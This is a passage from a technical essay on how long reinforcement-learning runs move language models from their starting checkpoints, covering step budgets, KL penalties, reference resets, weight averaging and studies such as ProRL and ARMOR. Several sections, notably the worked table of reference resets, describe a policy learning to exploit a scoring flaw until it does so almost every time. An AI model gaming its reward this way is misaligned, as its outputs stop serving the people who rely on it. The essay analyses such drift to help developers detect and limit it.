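Suppose that 1% of each update's KL divergence lies in that shared direction. With batches 20 times as large, the share rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/20), or 17%. By the quadratic approximation for small changes, the total divergence after 1,000 updates at the same learning rate is about 15 times what it was with the original batches. If the developer had instead run 20,000 updates at the original batch size, the factor would be about 370, although the approximation usually fails well before that. Larger batches therefore weaken a step limit even though the step budget stays the same, but they weaken it less than more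 updates do. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which increases the step budget.

#### Reading the split from a developer's report

Cursor doesn't break down its 20-fold increase for Composer 1.5, so the effective penalty strength may have fallen by any factor up to 20. For the later models, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* states that training never used the same prompt twice, and Cursor reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5. If the company kept its single-use rule and its batch size, much of the growth went into updates. In any run that uses each prompt once, T is the number of prompts divided by the number of prompts per update, so readers can calculate the step budget from a report that lists those two numbers and a learning rate.

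Some compute is spent generating responses that are never used to update the weights. Like DAPO, the recipe of Khatri and colleagues discards a group of responses if they all earned the same reward.

### Step budgets in one model family

DeepSeek has published enough settings to compare pretraining with reinforcement learning on the same model, since R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3's base model. Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. For most of pretraining, each update used 15,360 sequences of about 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens. The batches were smaller at first, and if their size grew linearly with the number of tokens processed, pretraining took about 243,000 updates.

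The learning rate rose to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there until the model had seen 10 trillion tokens, which adds about 36 to the summed learning rate. It then decayed gradually to a tenth of that rate over the next 4.3 trillion tokens, which adds 8.3. The last 500 billion tokens add 0.1, bringing the total to about 45.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Updates | Summed learning rate |
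|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | 243,000 | 45 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 2,000 | 0.015 |
| R1-Zero reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 10,400 | 0.031 |

Pretraining used 26 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, but its step budget was about 1,400 times as large. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from the learning rate, which was on average about 60 times as high in pretraining. Pretraining also had 23 times as many updates, but this increased GPU-hours and the step budget by about the same factor, because an update took 11 GPU-hours in pretraining and 10 in R1-Zero.

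The stage that taught the model to handle longer texts is a smaller example of the same pattern. It used more GPU-hours than all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning but had half the step budget.

Supervised fine-tuning can have a much larger summed learning rate than reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the developers fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples for two or three passes, with 128 examples per update and a learning rate that fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The summed learning rate is between 0.35 and 0.52, more than ten times that of R1-Zero's run. A developer who wants to know why a finished model differs from its base model should therefore look at the fine-tuning first, even if reinforcement learning used most of the post-training compute.

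If R1-Zero's developers had continued reinforcement learning until it had used as many GPU-hours as pretraining, with all the extra compute going to more updates, the run would have lasted about 274,000 updates and reached a step budget of 0.82. This is 26 times the original step budget, so the effective penalty strength would have fallen to 1/26 of its original value. The step budget would still have been only about 1/55 of pretraining's.

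The drop to 1/26 is the more relevant result for a developer who relies on the step limit. A comparison with pretraining only shows how far the model moved from random weights, and a tiny fraction of that distance could be enough to change its behaviour completely.

Pretraining budgets are growing too, so reinforcement learning compute must grow faster than pretraining compute to match it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, with up to 94.4 million tokens per update and a peak learning rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. That is about 350,000 updates and a summed learning rate of roughly 70.

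### Why the summed learning rate is only a rough upper bound

Under Adam, the summed learning rate is roughly the distance a weight would travel if every update moved it by the full learning rate in the same direction. Hardly any weight moves that far. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the Muon optimizer and rescales its updates to a typical size of 0.18 times the learning rate, to reuse learning rates meant for AdamW, a version of Adam. This suggests that an ordinary AdamW update in pretraining moves a weight by about a fifth of the learning rate.

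Updates also change sign. If each one had the full size of the learning rate but a random sign, the typical distance would be the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates. That is about 0.0003 for R1-Zero and 0.1 for pretraining, so the ratio of pretraining to R1-Zero shrinks from 1,400 to about 300.

Weight decay further limits how far pretraining can move the weights. At each update, DeepSeek-V3's optimizer shrank every weight by a fraction equal to a tenth of the learning rate. Over a summed learning rate of 45, this decay alone would reduce a weight to exp(−4.5), or about 1%, of its initial value, and it shrinks the effect of early updates in the same way. Even if all updates pointed in one direction, they could contribute no more than about 10 on the same scale, again roughly 300 times the figure for R1-Zero.

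The bound is loose for R1-Zero too. The developers initialized DeepSeek-V3's weights with a standard deviation of 0.006. The step budget of 0.031 is about five times that, large enough to replace a typical weight entirely. But the 86% of weights that Mukherjee and colleagues counted as unchanged moved far less than 0.031.

A developer therefore can't use the bound to show that a run is safe. It can rule out large changes only when it is much smaller than the weights themselves, which would require a learning rate or number of steps far below R1-Zero's. The ratio between stages is a little more informative, since some of the bound's looseness affects both stages, but the corrections above show that the ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of five. It also compares distances in weights, which poorly predict changes in output. Most of the early movement in pretraining goes into learning basic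 facts about language, because the network starts out producing noise, while reinforcement learning starts with a network in which small adjustments can redirect whole chains of reasoning.

### One bit per episode

Another reason to think that compute overstates change comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), in which the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much a model can learn from each token it processes. In pretraining, every token carries information about the next one. Identifying one of about 100,000 tokens takes about 16 bits, and each new token still supplies about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text.

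In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model generates an entire response and then receives at most one bit of information, and it receives that much only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 10% or 90% the reward carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% only 0.08. The maximum is 0.0001 bits per token for a response of 10,000 tokens and 0.000001 bits per token for a task that takes a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning supplies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

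R1-Zero fits this range. Its 10,400 updates used 5.3 million responses, so the correctness reward carried at most 5.3 million bits (about two thirds of a megabyte), or one bit per 126,000 parameters. A second reward, for correct formatting, can have added little once the model had learned the format. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits, which is around 300,000 times as many per GPU-hour as the correctness reward.

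If how much a model changes depended on how much information it gets from training, a reinforcement learning run with as much compute as pretraining would still change the model very little. Two findings seem to fit this: only a low share of weights changed in R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning on one task barely affects scores on others.

#### Why a few bits can still change behaviour greatly

The amount of information in the feedback limits the number of possible outcomes of training, but not how much those outcomes can differ. For example, a single bit of feedback could decide whether a model answers every question in English or in French, which would change nearly every token it writes.

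R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the formula for 0/1 rewards, a change of this size requires an average divergence of at least 0.96 nats per response on those problems, no matter how little compute or information produced it. Because the model applies what it learned to every later problem of the same kind, this divergence adds up. Over a billion responses, 0.96 nats per response comes to more than a billion bits of divergence from the starting checkpoint, while the training signal was only 5 million bits.

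The optimizer further weakens the argument that a model moves little when it receives little information. Under Adam, an update based on one bit from a million-token attempt can be as large as one based on millions of bits from ordinary text. When feedback is scarce, more of each update is noise, which also moves the model, so some of the movement may have nothing to do with the reward.

Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that the usefulness of a bit depends on what it is about. Whether an attempt at a task succeeded is almost always relevant to that task, whereas much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has very little value. He suggests that reinforcement learning has worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and that the shortage of information will show in a lack of breadth. DeepSeek's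 account of R1-Zero partly supports this, reporting strong results in mathematics and programming but limited performance in writing and general question answering. However, R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, which may explain its weaknesses just as well.

Depth without breadth is only partly reassuring for a developer who worries about drift. It suggests that most of the model's knowledge will survive a long run. But the model can still drift on the prompts where training concentrates, and it can carry a habit, such as a way of reasoning or a preferred language, over to other prompts.

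In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor reports that both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model now reaches correct solutions it would previously have missed. But both scores could also rise if reinforcement learning only reweighted solutions the model could already produce. For example, raising the success rate on a hard task from 0.1% to 1% raises the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 1.6% to 15%.

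#### The amount of information is not fixed

Ord's related estimate, based on OpenAI's charts for o1, is that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the improvement from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI replies that those charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms have probably raised the returns since then. As an example, it cites the recipe of Khatri and colleagues, whose performance rises more than twice as steeply with compute as standard GRPO's. If a developer gets more reward from the same compute, the model must also change more, because any given rise in the success rate requires a minimum divergence. Estimates from the o1 period of how much a model changes per unit of compute may therefore be too low for current runs.

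Developers can also supply more than one bit per attempt. Ord mentions partial credit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. Cursor gave more detailed feedback when training Composer 2.5. When the model makes a specific mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a short hint at that point in the text and computes how the hint changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint. A single correction adjusts the probabilities of many possible tokens at the place where the error occurred, whereas an ordinary reward would only mark the whole attempt as slightly worse.

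The loss for this method is a KL divergence, but it pulls the model toward its own hinted version, not back toward the starting checkpoint. A developer who sees a KL term in a training recipe should check which two distributions it compares before assuming it keeps the model close to that checkpoint.

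## What long training runs have shown and what can replace the step limit

Results from long reinforcement-learning runs vary widely. One run without a KL penalty improved steadily for 7,400 steps. Others began to do worse on new problems after 140 steps or fewer, and adding a penalty only delayed the decline. Several methods can replace the step limit when a run is too long for it to protect the model, but most of them limit something other than the total distance from the starting checkpoint.

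### ProRL: eight runs in a row with a KL penalty

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project in 2025 trained a small model for much longer than was usual at the time. Khatri and colleagues say the training took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's report on what appears to be the same training, describes eight consecutive runs on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The series started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned for reasoning.

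NVIDIA's developers kept a KL penalty largely to prevent entropy collapse, in which the model becomes so certain of its next tokens that its responses to a prompt are nearly identical and GRPO has little to compare. In a test without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. It fell less with a penalty of β = 0.0001, with the wider clip range from *DAPO*, or with a bonus that switched on when entropy dropped below a target. The developers combined the penalty with the wider clip range because the bonus needed careful tuning. The test suggests that a long GRPO run needs some way to keep responses varied, but this may not have to be a KL penalty, since the wider clip range helped on its own.

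A β of 0.0001 is too small to keep a policy close to its reference model. With a reward of 0 or 1, the penalty for a divergence of 100 nats per response would be only 0.01. Yet *Scaling Up RL* observes that the KL term can increasingly dominate the loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a revision that covers ProRL, gives this as the reason standard runs stall after a few hundred steps.

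The survey's formula for the gradient suggests how such a weak penalty could matter. Each sampled token gets a weight of roughly its advantage plus β(r − 1), where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. For most tokens, r is close to 1, so the KL part is close to 0. But if the policy samples a token whose probability it has cut to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value, the KL part is about 1 or more, as large as a typical advantage. A few such tokens could cause the sudden jumps in KL that NVIDIA saw, even if the average penalty stayed small.

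NVIDIA's developers had to intervene repeatedly to extend the training. When they continued the first run with the same settings, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, gains stopped and KL jumped. The developers responded by resetting the reference model and clearing the optimizer's running averages. After the first reset, validation scores rose again with the other settings unchanged. In the third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, so the developers added a penalty for responses that didn't end properly. Later they doubled the number of responses per prompt, and finally they doubled the maximum response length.

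Many of these changes coincided with resets, so the eight runs don't show how much the resets contributed. Even the second run, which kept the original settings, combined a new reference with a cleared optimizer. The repeated answers also suggest that text quality can decline in long runs. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize repetition, and the developers noticed it because response length rose.

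Over the whole process, scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in a box instead of the required tags. All five areas were part of the training data, so these scores don't measure abilities that the training left out.

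### 100,000 GPU-hours without a penalty

A long run can remain stable without a KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps with no KL term, and progress was so regular that a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose.

This stability depended on many other choices. The baseline recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses hit the length limit. Variants with a different clip range, a more precise calculation of the model's last layer or a different loss lasted for 5,000 to 7,000 GPU-hours. The final recipe combines several such changes and interrupts overlong reasoning with a phrase that prompts the model to answer. None of these changes pulls the policy back toward the starting checkpoint, so some breakdowns that seem to result from too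 much drift probably have other causes.

Khatri and colleagues tracked pass rates, entropy, cut-off responses and benchmark scores, none of which measures how far the model moved from its starting checkpoint. Entropy fell in every setting they tried, but they caution that it may not predict performance. Their evaluations concentrate on mathematics and code, the subjects of the training, and they leave a full study of generalization to others. With small batches, benchmark scores stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising, so a developer who watched only that pass rate would have missed the problem.

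The run also had a small step budget for the amount of compute it used. Its 7,400 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ give a budget of 0.0037, about an eighth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The supervised fine-tuning before it used 32 billion tokens in batches of 2 million, or 16,000 updates, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. If that rate was constant, the fine-tuning had a step budget of 0.48, about 130 times as large. The run is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make use of a great deal of compute, but weaker evidence about what happens at a large step budget.

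A comparison of short and long versions of one recipe would be more informative. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists suitable models from the open Olmo 3 family, each with 7 billion parameters. Their developers trained one version on mathematics and another on code, both directly from the base model, and trained the Olmo 3.1 versions of both for more steps. Olmo 3's main reasoning model had no KL penalty in its reinforcement-learning stage. Measuring each version's KL divergence from the base model on the same prompts would show how much the extra steps added to the drift.

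### Five epochs with a learned reward

Decline is more clearly documented in runs with a learned reward. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for up to five passes over the prompts (epochs). Their reward model compares responses along three dimensions, which roughly correspond to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. They rescaled each dimension separately so that none would dominate merely because its scores were larger.

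Their safeguard, which they call a drift controller, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each dimension and compares these shares with those at the start. It doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from its starting checkpoint. If one dimension's share grows too much, the policy may be exploiting it, so the controller lowers that dimension's weight and raises β. The table gives the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length, for reward models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

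| Reward model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
| 2 billion | on | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8 billion | off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion | on | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

All of these runs started with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. Without the controller, that penalty did not prevent a decline after the second epoch. Stopping after the second epoch would have worked almost as well as the controller for the larger reward model, with a win rate of 55.9 compared with the controller's best of 56.8. For the smaller reward model, stopping then would have been 2.5 points worse than using the controller. The controller's main benefit was that the developer did not have to find the right moment to stop.

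The smaller differences in the table may be noise. The controller acts only when its drift measure passes 0.2. In the run with the larger reward model and no controller, the measure had reached only 0.11 by the end of epoch 3. Yet the win rate at that point was 2.8 points higher with a controller whose threshold was 0.4. Unless the measure briefly rose much higher during training, that controller never acted, and the difference arose between two runs with effectively identical settings. The gaps of 9 and 11 points at epoch 5 are too large to dismiss as noise.

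A controller can also intervene too early. With a threshold of 0.05, the win rate at epoch 3 was 52.4, slightly lower than with no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that useful learning also shifts variation toward one dimension, so a very strict controller undoes some of that learning.

Their results on other tasks are encouraging but incomplete. After three epochs, the model's largest advantages over rival methods included those in coding and mathematics, which they describe as outside the data for the reward model and the policy. Because these comparisons are with other training methods, they don't show which abilities the model lost relative to the original Llama.

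### Decline with a correct answer key

Overoptimization can also happen when the reward is accurate. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems using DAPO, with no KL penalty and a reward that depended on a correct final answer. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked after 140 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after 70 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers conclude that the models learned patterns that worked on the training problems but did not generalize.

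Each of these steps contained 16 updates, so the step counts need converting before one can compare them with other runs:

| Run | Updates | Learning rate | Step budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Huang and colleagues) | 1,120 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0011 | Peak, then decline |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Huang and colleagues) | 2,240 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0022 | Peak, then decline |
| 8-billion-parameter model (Khatri and colleagues) | 7,400 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0037 | No decline |
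| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.031 | Large overall gain |

The runs that declined had the smallest step budgets, so no single budget separates safe runs from unsafe ones. Repeating the training problems may partly explain the decline. By step 140, the 7-billion-parameter model had trained about four times on each of roughly 17,000 prompts, for a total of about 72,000. Khatri and colleagues also repeated problems, but they used a set of 53,000 and permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

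### A penalty toward a fixed model

Huang and colleagues then tested whether a KL penalty would have prevented the decline. They resumed training from the best checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with that checkpoint as the reference model, at four penalty strengths. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy fell again after a delay. With β at 1, accuracy neither fell nor improved.

The idealized theory explains why the weaker penalties had so little effect. Under natural policy gradient, a penalty keeps the log-odds of success within 1/β of the reference model's value. With β = 0.1, the odds can grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while β = 1 allows a factor of only 2.7. But the theory doesn't explain why accuracy on new problems should fall, because it treats each prompt separately.

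Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty uses reverse KL, which can stay small even when the policy stops producing many of the reference model's solutions and repeats a few. Forward KL increases when solutions are lost in this way. After 100 steps of further training, stronger penalties had reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much less.

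But their explanation is incomplete. Their main experiments put the k3 estimator directly into the loss, where it follows the gradient of forward KL and should in theory have protected the abandoned solutions. Results were much the same with k2, which follows the gradient of reverse KL. A likelier cause is that both estimators use only responses the policy generates. Once a solution stops appearing in those samples, no penalty computed from them can bring it back.

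*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) makes a different objection to the usual KL penalty, arguing that it limits performance by preventing a model from finding solutions outside the reference model's range. This is convincing for strong penalties. But at β = 0.001, the optimal policy can multiply a correct answer's probability relative to a wrong one's by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the limit comes almost entirely from what the model happens to sample, and dropping the penalty would not remove it.

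#### The base model as the reference

Huang and colleagues also tried using the base model as the reference when they resumed from the best checkpoint. Performance deteriorated rapidly, though they mention this only in a footnote and give no figures or penalty strengths.

A simple reason is that the policy had already moved some distance from the base model. A penalty toward the model from which training resumes has no effect at first, but a penalty toward an older reference affects training immediately. In the idealized case, if training has already raised the log-odds of success by more than 1/β, the penalty outweighs the reward and lowers the success rate. A developer who adds a penalty toward the base model late in a run may therefore undo learning, even if the same penalty would have been harmless when applied from the start.

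Using the best checkpoint as the reference avoids this immediate pull, but the penalty then protects only what that checkpoint already does. Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its AIME score, so the penalty also protects any bad habits that the model had acquired by then and that AIME doesn't detect.

#### Sampling from the reference model

Huang and colleagues' method that did work, ARMOR, adds the reference model's responses to the training data. Each group of 16 contains 15 responses from the current policy and one correct response from the reference model. This keeps older solutions in the samples after the policy has stopped producing them. The method also computes the probability ratio for each update from a mixture of the two models, with 6% to 13% of the weight on the reference model. Sampling the extra responses increases the computation needed for generation by about a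 quarter.

| Model and original method | Extra steps | Mathematics | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 200 | 40.6 → 45.8 | 38.3 → 42.5 | 43.9 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 240 | 43.1 → 44.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 | 43.3 → 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 220 | 45.6 → 54.3 | 49.9 → 56.3 | 65.6 → 68.9 |

Each arrow starts at the best checkpoint of the original run. QAE is a variant that gives most responses no weight in the update. GPQA contains difficult science questions and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, so both test abilities outside the training on mathematics. Scores on both improved in two cases and declined slightly in the QAE run. Huang and colleagues suggest that longer training increased forgetting in that run, and that QAE often discarded the reference model's responses.

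Experiments that used only part of the method support the sampling explanation. Accuracy rose and later collapsed when training used the mixed ratio without reference responses. Training with reference responses and the ordinary objective stayed stable but reached a lower peak. The experiments covered a few hundred extra steps on mathematics, and the comparison omits scores from before the first stage of reinforcement learning. They therefore show that the method can preserve a good checkpoint, but not how close the final model is to the base model.

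### Resets limit each segment and leave the total open

A reference reset lets training continue when a penalty has become too restrictive, but it also resets the measured KL divergence to zero. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million exploit earns a reward of 1.2 and a correct answer earns 1. Suppose a developer trains with β = 0.1 until the policy settles, makes it the new reference and repeats this seven times. Each segment multiplies every response's probability by exp(10r), where r is the response's reward, before rescaling.

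| Segment | Probability of the exploit | KL from the segment's own reference (nats) | KL from the original checkpoint (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.001 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.19 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 62% | 0.47 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.25 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.05 | 13.6 |

After the first segment, each segment moves the policy by less than half a nat. The eight values measured within segments add up to 3.3 nats, but the final policy is 13.6 nats from the original checkpoint and exploits the flaw almost every time. If the original reference had been kept throughout, the policy would have stayed in the first row however long training lasted.

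Short stages without a penalty add up in the same way. Eight runs with ηT = 10, each starting where the last one ended, produce exactly the policies in this table, yet a developer could truthfully call every stage short. This matters for a model trained in separate stages for mathematics, code and conversation, especially if different teams run them and each team measures change from the checkpoint it received.

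In practice, segments usually end before the policy settles, which weakens the penalty further. The penalty has no gradient right after a reset, so with a small β and frequent resets it may have almost no effect. DeepSeek's resets divided R1-Zero's run into 26 segments, and β was 0.001. Such a penalty may smooth training, but it does little to limit the total change.

### Keeping the original reference without blocking learning

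Results from long runs seem to conflict with Verma's advice to keep the original reference, which is meant to guard against a policy that drifts while its held-out score falls. NVIDIA found that a fixed reference can restrict learning by penalizing useful changes. With ARMOR on the 7-billion-parameter model, resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher accuracy than never resetting it.

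Resetting the reference too often can eventually lower accuracy. When Huang and colleagues reset it at every step on Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose quickly and later fell. Resetting at every step for only the first 110 or 180 steps and then freezing the reference kept the early gains and prevented the decline. With the QAE method, runs with and without resets ended at similar levels. It seems most useful to move the reference while the model is still learning quickly and keep it fixed later.

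The developer can avoid much of the conflict by using separate models for the penalty and for measurement. The penalty can use a recent checkpoint so that learning continues. The developer keeps the original checkpoint and, before each reset, measures KL from it and repeats the tests of untrained abilities. In the exploit example, the developer would have seen this divergence rise from 2.5 to 3.9 nats before the fifth reset, while the exploit's share was still 18%. Measuring only from the current reference, the developer would have seen just 0.19 nats.

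NVIDIA often reset the reference model after validation scores had fallen or stopped improving. If the model has just become worse, copying it into the reference means the KL penalty will hold training close to the worse behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared starting ARMOR from the best checkpoint, at step 140, with starting from a degraded one at step 200. Both runs recovered, but the one from step 140 reached a markedly higher peak. Going back to the best checkpoint before resetting is therefore safer than resetting in place.

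The reward determines how strongly to prefer the original reference model. If a scoring error could give a rare response a high reward, a fixed penalty is the only restraint discussed here that stays equally strong however long the run lasts. If the reward comes from a reliable answer key, total divergence on the training prompts is limited in theory, and the stronger reason to keep the original reference is to detect forgetting on other prompts.

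### Mixing in older data

A developer can also add ordinary text to the training data, as OpenAI did with pretraining text for InstructGPT. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] + γ · E[ ln π(z) ],

where z is a passage from the older data and γ sets its weight. Apart from a constant, the added term is minus γ times the forward KL from the distribution of that text to the model. It therefore penalizes the model for making the older text improbable.

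Adding pretraining text to each update covers prompts that reinforcement learning never uses, which an ordinary KL penalty on the training prompts doesn't. The effect lasts for the whole run if the developer keeps the share of pretraining text constant. But it doesn't directly limit drift on the reinforcement-learning prompts, where an exploit would appear. Because pretraining text represents the base model's behaviour, it may also weaken habits the model acquired in supervised fine-tuning, such as answering in the form of a conversation.

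Responses sampled from the starting checkpoint would match those habits more closely. They need to be numerous or newly sampled, since Chen and colleagues saw forgetting when a model trained twice on only five stored samples per prompt. ARMOR applies this idea narrowly, using only correct responses to the training problems. Preserving refusals, conversation and other behaviour that the run doesn't train would require separate prompts.

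### Averaging the weights with the start

Weight averaging is done after training ends. The developer adds a fraction a of the final weights to a fraction 1 − a of the starting weights. For a softmax table trained with natural policy gradient, this multiplies each logit's total change by a, so the result is exactly the policy the run had at a budget of a · ηT.

In the exploit example, taking an equal average of the original checkpoint and the policy after eight segments reduces the effective budget from 80 to 40. This lowers the exploit's probability from 99% to 3% and the divergence from 13.6 to 2.5 nats. Averaging also works across any number of resets and stages, as long as the developer still has the original weights.

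For other kinds of training, averaging the initial and final weights is not the same as stopping earlier. On a quadratic loss, a run of length 100 covers all of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature 10 and 63% of it in a direction with curvature 0.01. Equal averaging reduces these to 50% and 32%, while stopping at t = 10 would have left them at 100% and 9.5%. Compared with stopping earlier, averaging keeps less of what the model learned quickly and more of what it learned slowly, which is undesirable if the late changes are the harmful ones.

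A neural network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so neither calculation guarantees that an averaged language model will work well. But averaging requires no further training, so a developer can try several values of a and measure KL and held-out scores for each. If KL drops a lot while the scores hardly fall, much of the movement was unnecessary for the task.

### Whether a heavily trained model is still a conditioned predictor

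Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible that some reinforcement learning merely conditions a text predictor. This view becomes less informative about a model as training gets heavier. In the idealized case it remains formally true however long training runs, because every policy in the table of resets is the starting distribution reweighted by reward. But after eight segments, training has multiplied the odds of the exploit relative to a correct answer by e¹⁶, or about 9 million. The policy then depends mainly on which outputs the reward scores highest, and the predictor's original probabilities have almost no influence.

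The decline that Huang and colleagues observed is another problem for describing training as conditioning. If training had conditioned the model on the statement "this solution is correct", accuracy on new problems should not have fallen while accuracy on the training problems rose. A different condition, such as "this solution resembles those that earned reward in training", fits the results, but only after the fact, and a developer could not have used it to predict when accuracy would start to fall.

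A long run also does not prove that the model has stopped being a predictor and become an agent that pursues reward. Memorized shortcuts and lost variety can lower accuracy without any such change. A better test would take versions of the same model with shorter and longer training, give them new evidence about the text's author or setting, and compare how they respond. If the longer-trained model increasingly ignored evidence that changed the base model's predictions, describing it as a predictor would be failing in the way that matters for safety. Pairs such as the Olmo 3 and 3.1 models would suit this test because the two models in each pair share a base model and one was trained for longer.
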